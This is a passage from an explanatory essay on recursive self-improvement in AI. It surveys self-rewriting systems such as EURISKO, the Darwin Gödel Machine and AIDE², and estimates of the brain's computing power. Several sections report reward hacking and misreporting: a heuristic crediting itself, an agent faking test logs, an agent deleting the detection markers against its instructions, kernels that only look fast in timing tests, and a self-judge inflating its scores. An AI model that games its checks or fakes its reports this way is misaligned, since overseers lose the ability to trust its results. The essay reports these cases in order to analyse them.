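That would be the likely result for any realistic task, and the first reason is the size of the search. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. A program of length l gets 1/K^l of the time, where K is the number of instructions in the programming language. Suppose, for illustration, that K is 50 and the shortest program that writes the required proof is 20 instructions long. Its share is about one part in 10^34. At 10^15 steps per second, the searcher would need about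 twenty times the age of the universe to give that program a single step. Schmidhuber can still call the method optimal in a technical sense, because this factor stays the same however hard the proof is. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof with the slow one.

The axioms are a further problem. Schmidhuber gives examples of easy proofs. In one, repeatedly pressing a lever earns the most reward, so the machine should stop preparing and start pressing. It may also be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the machine's own subroutines is worthwhile. But whether a new training method produces a better language model depends on an immense amount of human writing and on what people want from the model. Nobody has axioms from which the answer follows, so developers find out by training a model.

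Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine must miss some real improvements. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, because where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". Humans can't prove those statements either, but engineers constantly adopt changes they cannot prove useful, because the changes did well in trials. A machine that required proof would have rejected most of the changes that made deep learning work.

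Working systems therefore use evidence in place of proof. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a system change itself when the statistical evidence for a change is strong enough, with a limit on the total risk across all its changes. The limit on total risk matters because bad changes accumulate. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a system that tries 1,000 useless changes will keep about 50 of them. A stricter test keeps fewer bad changes, but it needs more compute or misses more good ones.

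### Fixed tests and the compounding test

A system that relies on evidence to improve depends on its evaluator, the test or judge that decides which changes to keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classifies them by evaluator. In "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, such as a set of programming problems with known answers. In "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the process of improvement, with no fixed external standard. Nearly all the papers describe the bounded kind.

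Chen and colleagues also found that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluator is most reliable. They ranked formal proof checkers as the most reliable and a system's evaluation of its own work as the least. This helps explain why so few researchers have tried open-ended self-improvement. A system that evaluates its own work can come to reward its own mistakes. Even with a reliable evaluator, it can keep improving at a task that is no longer worth doing.

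But a system can get better at improving itself even when the standard it is judged by stays fixed. A chess program that its makers judge by its results against a fixed set of opponents could still become steadily better at finding improvements to its play. And a program that is free to rewrite its own criteria may only make the test easier. The distinction between bounded and open-ended improvement shows how far a system has moved from human standards, which matters a great deal for safety, but it doesn't show whether the system's gains help it make further gains.

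A direct test of whether a system has become better at improving itself is to give it and its predecessor the same starting point and the same compute, and see which one produces the better next improvement.

Two hypothetical programs, A and B, both score 100 on some measure of skill. Each gets the same amount of compute every round, at first enough to try 100 small changes to itself, and one change in ten adds a point. After the first round both score 110. A changed only how it solves problems, but some of B's changes also reduced the compute each trial needs, so B can now try 120 changes per round. In the second round A gains 10 points and B gains 12. If B's compute per trial falls by the same proportion every round, after ten rounds A scores 200 and B about 360.

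The compounding test can distinguish A from B, which the scores after the first round could not. Given identical copies of a program to improve and equal compute, the original B finds improvements worth 10 points and the revised B finds 12, while both versions of A find 10. The copies have to be identical because easy improvements tend to be found first, so a good improver working on a nearly perfect program may find less than a bad improver working on a poor one.

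Passing the test does not guarantee rapid growth, because the gains can shrink, as in Chalmers's halving series. Suppose improvements become harder to find, so that in each round a trial is only 70% as likely to succeed as in the round before. A then gains 10, 7 and 4.9 points in its first three rounds and never reaches 134. B gains 10, 8.4 and 7.1 and never reaches 163. B still passes the test in every round, but its gains shrink towards zero. Whether growth speeds up depends on how fast the improver gets better compared with how fast the work gets harder.

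The few real results look more like this second version. Liu and colleagues describe a test of MetaRSI-v1 in which a revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, while the unrevised one gained 4.9. After five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, and the gains were shrinking for both. These figures exclude the resources used to revise the improver, which the researchers counted separately. A similar comparison for another system, AIDE², found almost no difference, but it had only three runs on each side. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), similarly concludes that some systems have become better at producing their own updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliably accelerating improvement.

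Yampolskiy's stricter standard requires a truly recursive system to "get better at getting better" without diminishing returns, and MetaRSI-v1 plainly fails it. The weaker standard seems more useful because it separates whether gains feed back at all from how large they are.

The test must hold compute equal. Almost any system does better with more chips or memory, and Yampolskiy does not count such gains as recursive, because they don't make the system better at improving itself. He would count designing a faster kind of memory, but not buying more of the same kind.

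### Three hard cases

A language model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer before replying. This leaves the model unchanged, so it is not recursive self-improvement. If its developers then train it on the best of those answers, it keeps the gain. It becomes a candidate for a seed AI only if training also makes it better at producing the next set of training answers, which the developers must check by comparing it with the old model.

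In another common arrangement, one program tunes another, for example by trying thousands of settings for a training run and choosing the best. Only the tuned program improves, so the next search is no better than the last. That changes if the tuned program then does some of the tuner's work. For example, a search that produces a better language model is part of a loop if the model then writes a better search program.

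The hardest case to classify is an AI company whose staff use its current model to build the next one. The company as a whole does everything on the list. It understands its models well enough to change them, proposes and tests changes, and keeps the ones that help, and the next model may make its staff more productive. The model alone does only part of this. Yampolskiy calls such arrangements "indirect" recursive improvement, and in 2015 he doubted that human scientists with better software tools counted as self-improvement, since the scientists stayed the same. His doubt was reasonable when the tools were text editors and compilers, but it is weaker now that the tools write much of the code.

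Applying the compounding test to a company would be very expensive. A fair comparison would need two teams with equal skill and compute, one using the old model and one using the new, and each would have to build a successor. A company that releases a better model every year has usually also bought more chips and hired more people, so its record does not show how much of the gain came from the previous model.

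### What the "self" is

Eric Drexler thinks the word "self" has misled people. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he contrasts the old picture of one machine rewriting itself into a superintelligence with what he sees in AI research, where many specialised tools each remove some obstacle for the people who build the next tools. For example, researchers once had to work out by hand, for each kind of neural network, the formulas for adjusting its parameters during training. Software such as Theano automated that step, and far more people could then work on neural networks. No single tool has to be generally intelligent, because people can gradually automate the task of combining tools.

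Drexler thinks AI is already improving AI and that full automation of research tasks is a matter of time. His account of how the field has worked so far is clearly closer to the truth than the old picture. But a network of tools and people that improves itself is weak evidence about what would happen without the people. The researchers may be supplying the abilities that the tools lack, and the network's progress would look much the same from outside whether or not they were.

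The technology writer Eryk Salvaggio is more sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He argues that where one draws the boundary around a system affects what it appears able to do. Chen and colleagues remark that every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment, and Salvaggio asks where the signals come from. He compares a loop with no new source of signals to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces only a howl. Running many copies of one model does not help much, because they all had the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas.

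This is a good objection to a sealed system, but a seed AI does not have to be sealed. A program can get information that was not in its training by running code or carrying out an experiment, without asking anyone. Salvaggio's point is stronger where no automatic check exists, as in deciding which research question deserves a year's work. People outside the loop still provide much of the signal in those cases, and describing the model as improving "itself" leaves them out.

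Even a machine that worked alone would not keep the same self in any simple sense. Yampolskiy notes that after enough rounds of self-improvement, new code would have replaced most of the original. He suggests that such a system is really trying to build a different system that is better at the same goals. Yudkowsky distinguishes between an AI that has a model of something with its own name and an AI that knows the model is of itself. He argues that this difference affects behaviour. For example, the first step of a three-step plan is worth taking only if the planner expects to carry out the other two. A language model that helps to train its successor fits this standard awkwardly, because a different model will carry out the later steps.

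Under the functional definition, that successor must take over the work of improvement and do it better, whether or not it is the same self. Applying the definition also requires deciding which system is meant, because the skill needed depends on it. A model that must do everything on the list alone has to be good at choosing problems and judging results as well as writing code, but one that works with several hundred researchers can speed up the loop while still poor at most of those things.

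## Programs that rewrite themselves

Researchers have built several programs that change themselves, test the changes and keep the ones that help. People decided in advance which parts each program could change and what would count as an improvement, and those two decisions explain much of how each one turned out.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO in 1976 because his earlier program, AM (for Automated Mathematician), was producing few good new concepts. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for altering and combining them. From these it developed concepts of arithmetic and prime numbers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that at AM's best, 62.5% of its new concepts were good, but that the rate fell below 10% after the first 200 discoveries.

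Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets but AM was now applying to numbers. In EURISKO he therefore stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so that heuristics could alter heuristics. In an example from Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), one heuristic had often been useful, and another advised generalising whatever had often been useful. EURISKO made a looser version of the first by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The looser version's conditions were met much more often, but it didn't help more often, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO also wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one, which it kept, that forbade this kind of change.

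EURISKO's best-known success was at Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated about 10,000 battles between them and turned the results into design rules, using 1,300 hours of computing time. It won the 1981 national tournament with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, while most human players brought about 20 ships with enormous guns. It won again in 1982 under new rules.

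The simulated battles were an excellent test of EURISKO's designs because they used the same rules as the tournament. But the rules modeled war poorly, and much of what EURISKO found was loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

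EURISKO had a lot of help from Lenat, who reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of running time, removed bad heuristics and rewarded good ones. He divided the credit for the win about 60/40 between himself and the program, and thought neither could have won alone.

One of EURISKO's heuristics, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat was excited, but then found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. An ordinary safeguard would not have stopped this for long, because the rules could change any of EURISKO's code. Lenat finally moved a small part of the program to where no rule could change it.

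EURISKO never became able to improve without Lenat. He explained that such programs stall because blind changes work only if useful ideas are short in the language the program uses. AM's early concepts took a line or two of code, so a small change often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took around 60 lines, and nearly every change ruined them. Lenat got EURISKO working by splitting heuristics into many labelled parts of about three lines each. Each new subject then needed new kinds of part, and EURISKO only rarely added one itself. Its attempts to rewrite the code that controlled it always produced bugs. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) drew a similar lesson from the project, that a discovery program needs a close match between the form and the meaning of what it writes.

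The 1982 win is the best sign that EURISKO's earlier gains helped it make new ones. The organisers released the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, which Lenat said would have been too little time the year before. EURISKO managed in that time by using general heuristics from 1981, such as a preference for designs that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. However, Lenat never ran the old and new heuristics on the same problem with equal computing time, and he had been editing them throughout. EURISKO therefore made lasting gains, but it has no result on the compounding test.

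### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models removed much of the difficulty EURISKO had with long code, because they can usually make a sensible change to a program of many pages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used them in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) to build a practical version of the Gödel machine that uses tests instead of proofs. Their system improves a coding agent, which can rewrite the Python program around its language model but not the model itself.

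The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
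4. The system tries the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the very best get a further 140. (These are the numbers for the main benchmark.)
5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from fairly mundane changes. For example, later agents could replace a chosen piece of text without rewriting the whole file, or make several attempts at a task and ask a model to pick the best.

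These gains last because they are in code that every later task uses. They also persist when the model changes. When Zhang and colleagues switched the agents to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

The system also did better with the archive than without it. The version without the archive always rewrote its latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder to find. In the best agent's line of descent, the agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents, and a system that discarded such agents would have lost that line.

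Another comparison comes close to the compounding test. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes, so the improver stayed the same while the agents got better. This version improved at first and then levelled off, reaching 39% on SWE-bench against 50% for the full system, according to the technology blog 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. This is decent evidence that the revised agents were better at revising agents. It would be stronger if the two versions had used equal compute in each round, but that is doubtful because some of the later agents make several attempts at each task. Even in the full system, the archive and the rule for choosing parents, which are part of the improver, stayed fixed.

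In the same experiments, the language model in the first agent sometimes cheated when its input became very long, writing out a test command and its result as plain text without running anything. One log lists six tests as passed, though none had been run. The fault came from the model rather than from self-improvement, but Zhang and colleagues did a separate run of 150 rounds to try to remove it.

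The test for faked tool use relied on special markers that the agent's program put in the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that is faking tool use tends to copy these markers into its own text, so a checking function looked for them there. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as deleting faked results. Another scored 2 after only two changes in its line by removing the markers from the log, although its instructions said to leave them alone. This left the checking function with nothing to find but did not fix the fault.

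Researchers call this reward hacking: a system raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. H59 was an early example.

### AIDE²

The start-up Weco AI tried to improve research skill directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent receives a program and a way to score it, then tests edits to the program until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. The outer agent looks at how earlier versions of the inner agent performed and proposes a new one.

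Each version attempts three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, solving contest problems that are impractical to solve exactly, and improving the software around other language models. It receives a public score while it works, but a private score, calculated on data it has no access to, determines whether the rewrite is kept. The dollar limit prevents a version from winning by spending more.

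In eight days without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. Its private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Seven was a good result for this system, since two more complete runs kept two and four rewrites.

The first version always worked on its highest-scoring solution and reread its entire history at most steps. The final version divides its effort among five general approaches, and every five steps it tries its best solution with a different approach. It also reads a short summary instead of the history. By the end of a run, the summary made its prompts about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks below, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

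Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Unseen benchmark | First agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
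| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent clearly beats the first one on all four benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. Its lead over the human-built agent is large on two benchmarks and small on the other two. Most of the gain came by step 47. The two rewrites AIDE² accepted later helped on programming contests but made little difference on the other benchmarks.

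The gains therefore last and generalise, but they may not be recursive. Throughout those eight days, the outer agent was Weco's human-built one. It edited each successful rewrite in turn, but no rewrite replaced it as the editor. In Yudkowsky's terms, this looks more like weak self-improvement than strong.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the stronger claim with what they call an ignition test. They gave the outer job to the agent from step 47 and compared it with the human-built agent. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40. The step-47 agent may therefore make improvements faster, but three runs each are too few to tell, and more would have been prohibitively expensive.

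The result is a little better for AIDE² than it sounds, because matching an agent engineered over two years is respectable. But the first inner agent was never tried as the editor, so nobody knows whether its descendant is a better editor.

### Changing the model itself

A better program around a fixed language model can improve its results only up to a point. SEAL, a system from MIT, changes the model's parameters. As 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 explains, the model reads new input and writes its own training data, sometimes with suggested training settings. Ordinary training on that data then updates the model. A second layer of training rewards the model for writing data that improves its test results.

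After two rounds of this second layer, accuracy on questions about newly learned facts rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. In a separate experiment with a small Llama model, the success rate at adapting to new puzzles from a few examples rose from 20% to 72.5%. SEAL arguably produced a better improver, since the model got better at teaching itself, but this claim is narrow because people designed the second layer and it stayed the same throughout. Repeated updates can also damage what the model already knew, so SEAL's developers recommend keeping plain facts in an external store.

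In Self-Rewriting, a model edits its own parameters directly. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, with improvements in eight successive rounds. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image benchmark from 7% to 70%. Smaller models did not benefit or became worse. This would be consistent with the conjecture that self-improvement fails below some level of ability, but results from a few model sizes are weak evidence for a threshold.

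Eight rounds of gains are impressive for a method that sounds so crude, but they don't show whether the editor improved, because a fixed editor could also find eight useful changes in a row. A gain in mathematics is also much narrower than a gain in general capability.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each change automatically and builds new versions from the best ones. It doesn't rewrite itself, but it achieved a 23% speedup in a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) in the software that trains Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

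These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that, so AlphaEvolve would have to speed up other parts of the software to save much more. Unlike most results in this area, the saving comes from a production system. But it makes Gemini cheaper to train without making it better at finding faster kernels. Google could use the saved time for a slightly larger training run, which might make the next model slightly better at finding them.

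### Choosing agents that improve well

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parent agents mainly by how well they solve programming tasks. This assumes that an agent that programs well is also good at improving itself, which is plausible because self-improvement is a programming task. But Liu and colleagues warn that a rising task score does not establish this assumption.

Later systems try to deal with this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, using a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents let the system rewrite the procedure that makes the changes, including a part that the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves fixed.

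Judging agents by their descendants seems to help, but not dramatically. In a comparison that Huxiu reports, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 88.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 86.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed a little over a third of the time. Its search is more efficient, but people designed that search. Finding out whether the agents it discovers are better at making improvements than their ancestors would take another comparison.

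There is limited evidence that a program can make itself a better improver. The clearest comes from MetaRSI-v1, whose revised improver beat the unrevised one over five rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver also supports this, SEAL shows such a gain for one narrow skill, and AIDE²'s results are inconclusive.

### The evaluator

All these loops had a fairly definite score that was easy to obtain, whether from a simulated battle, a set of software tests or a timer. They needed one because a loop can only improve what its evaluator measures. EURISKO's fleet designs, for example, were superb in the game Traveller but nearly useless to a real navy. A loop will also keep changes that benefit from the evaluator's mistakes as readily as it keeps real improvements.

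Hiding the evaluator helps. In their run on faked tool use, Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent, and they found more hacking when they left the functions visible. In AIDE², about a quarter of the working rewrites that failed on the private score had beaten the current best on the public score. If the system had used only the public score, it could have adopted changes that made it worse.

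Agents can still reward-hack when a test is hidden. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up kernels, timed each kernel by itself, and then ran the kernels in real training programs. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it had looked faster in the timing test but crashed or lost more than half of its gain in real use. The rate was 55% for the first agent, 39% for the human-built agent and 32% for the final agent. The drop from the first agent to the final one is encouraging because nothing in the selection process rewarded honest solutions on these tasks, but nobody has worked out which of the final agent's changes caused it.

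Hidden scores also become less reliable with repeated use, because a rewrite can pass by luck and become the basis for every later one. Several of the rewrites that AIDE² rejected scored within 0.007 of the current best, well inside the normal variation. The four outside benchmarks are therefore more convincing than the private grade.

The agent's access to its evaluator also matters. One of the scoring scripts for AIDE² had a fault that made it crash on every test case if a single one failed. The final agent includes a helpful patch that prevents this. But an agent that can repair its own scoring code could probably also corrupt it, so Lenat's solution of putting some code out of reach still looks sensible.

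Many worthwhile goals have no automatic score. A model can judge the results instead, but then somebody has to check its judgments. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) describes a system called Meta-Rewarding, in which a model also rated the quality of its own judgments. Over time, the model drifted towards giving high scores.

Good checking is expensive. A study of what it calls the "RSI tax", summarised by Huxiu, found that checking accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. The experiments above are consistent with this finding. Zhang and colleagues tested in stages because running every agent on every task would have cost too much. Weco could afford to use a powerful model as the outer agent because proposing a rewrite costs much less than testing it.

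Self-rewriting programs can save money by testing their changes less. ELITE produces several variants of an agent, compares their code and merges the parts that fit together, without running the variants on any tasks while doing so. It raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored about one point higher but took nearly nine times as long. So extensive testing may add very little when software can be judged by reading its code. This approach seems unlikely to work for a model's parameters, which nobody can read that way.

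Checking takes even more computing when the model itself changes. SEAL has to train and test a model for every set of study material it tries. Zhang and colleagues wanted their agents to be able to rewrite the underlying model's training too, but left this for later because it needed too much computing.

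## How the brain's computing power is estimated

Nobody has built a program that keeps improving itself without people, so the hardware it would need can't be measured directly. Writers have instead based their estimates on the human brain, the only known device that does everything a human mind does, including AI research. If a computer performs as many operations per second as a brain but can't do the same work, the cause is something other than too few operations.

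The brain has no rating in FLOP/s, though, and people disagree about how informative one would be. Grace (2015) describes two extremes, with most possibilities lying between them. If the brain uses fairly easy ideas, human-level AI should appear about as soon as somebody can afford the hardware. If it depends on methods nobody knows, "unimaginable warehouses of hardware" might be needed to make up for the missing ideas.

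### Scaling up from the retina

In the early 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that a mainframe computer was far too slow even for simple stereo vision in real time. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy joked that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs from "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

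Moravec wanted a number, and he got one from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs already did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, calculates as follows:

1. The retina checks about a million small patches of the image for edges and movement, ten times a second.
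2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second.

This allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Moravec thought that was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that would reproduce what a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each one.

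The third step is the least reliable. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold.

### Counting signals at synapses

Another approach is to count what the brain's parts do. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses. The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

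operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Multiplying 10^14 synapses by one signal per second and one operation per signal gives an estimate of 10^14 operations per second. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil also assumed 10^14 synapses, but with 200 calculations per second at each, which gives 2 × 10^16. The 200-fold difference comes entirely from the assumed rate per synapse.

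In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounds to 10^17. He thinks the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, since the brain seems to have a lot of redundancy. The calculation treats a bit as an operation, which is convenient but hard to justify.

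The best evidence on how often neurons fire comes from the brain's energy use. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) cites Peter Lennie's 2003 estimate that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire an average of 0.16 times a second. At 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body. Some neurons briefly fire over 100 times a second, but an average of 100 or 200 looks impossible. Older recordings may also have made the average seem too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

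The number of operations per signal is harder to settle. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. If the exact timing and shape of that change matter, modeling it takes more operations. Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, allowed at least 40 FLOP for this step alone.

The estimates rise steeply as the simulation becomes more detailed. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked in 2008 what it would take to emulate a human brain. Grace reports that participants in their workshop found three levels of detail most plausible. Simulating a network of spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s, adding the electrical behaviour within cells would take 10^22, and adding their chemistry would take 10^25. These estimates are for copying a brain, which may be much harder than matching its abilities.

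Hall made the same distinction in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, in a passage that the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* reprints. He estimated that copying the brain neuron by neuron would require 10^16 operations per second. Mature software that does the same jobs by better methods might need only 10^13 to 10^14, and Hall's best guess was in the middle of that range. He also gave a figure of 10^11, about the speed of a top-end PC at the time, for Marvin Minsky's view that existing computers were adequate.

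### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He compared four ways to estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the brain.

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, a more careful version of counting signals. Taking 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, he gets 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks this is also enough to cover the processing that determines whether each neuron fires and the changes in synapses during learning. The brain has other kinds of signal, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, but most of these are slower or less precise, and he guesses that they add little to the total.

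The functional method takes the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, which he put at 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is equivalent to between 10^3 and 10^6 retinas, depending on whether one scales by neurons, volume, energy or another measure, so his figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and signalling that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict its output more fully need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

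In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith also estimates the brain's computing power from the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see. A network that classifies images needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, roughly the speed at which people recognise them. His middle case supposes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computation, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and more extreme assumptions widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. He calls these inputs "very made-up", so the result's agreement with the mechanistic range only weakly supports that range.

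The limit method sets an upper bound on the brain's computing power. Under a law of physics called Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which is enough energy for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. An ordinary computer erases at least one bit per FLOP, so even an ideal one running on 20 watts could not exceed about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This bound might not apply to the brain if it computes in a way that erases few bits, but most of the experts who discussed the question with Carlsmith seem to have thought that matching the brain would take far less computing power anyway.

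The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) assumes that the brain has the same ratio of communication to computation as a supercomputer, which gives 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single 2017 chip, the V100, which points to 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith checked neither estimate, and the gap between them suggests the method is not yet very useful.

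Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a human brain does, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%.

A speed is "enough" here if, for every mental task a brain can perform, some program running at that speed could turn the same inputs into equally good outputs. One of Carlsmith's examples is reading a scientific paper and writing a competent review of it within a week. The definition requires only that such a program could exist, and Carlsmith warns that it might be very hard to create. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs.

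This is also not an estimate of the minimum computing power needed. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough for a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

Knowing how much computing power a brain needs is little help in writing the software, as the worm *C. elegans* shows. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Any laptop is fast enough to run a simple model of these neurons. Yet as of 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

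### A gaming PC or a thousand chips

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and argues for the low end of its range. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15 and thinks one FLOP per signal is plenty, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s.

Byrnes regards even this as a very conservative upper bound, because good software would not simulate neurons at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. For this reason Byrnes would lower the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, though he admits that he doesn't justify that number. The principle seems right, but how much it saves depends on how the brain's algorithms work, which nobody knows.

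Most AI runs on chips called graphics processing units, or GPUs. The GPU in a high-end gaming PC of 2023 could perform about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such PC could run an AI as able as John von Neumann at human speed, once people had known how to build such an AI for a few years.

Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that there is much less room for improvement. Sending or processing a signal reliably takes a minimum amount of energy. Cannell calculates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt and its synapses about the same, and he estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts. If he is right, the brain's energy use is within a factor of ten or so of the physical minimum for a machine of its kind and size. He infers that AI will match the brain only when chips are also near their limits, and that it will have to work much as the brain does.

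However, the argument is about energy per operation. A brain could use very little energy per operation and still perform many operations that an AI researcher doesn't need. Cannell explicitly leaves aside how good the mind's software is, and he accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. A company can also use more electricity than a brain does.

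Cannell and Byrnes give fairly similar estimates of the number of operations. Cannell assumes about 2 × 10^14 synapses, one signal per synapse every two seconds and up to ten operations per signal, which comes to between 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second. But they disagree about the hardware needed because of memory. Cannell thinks running a brain-sized network takes about 1,000 GPUs, while Byrnes thinks one will probably be enough.

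### Memory and moving data

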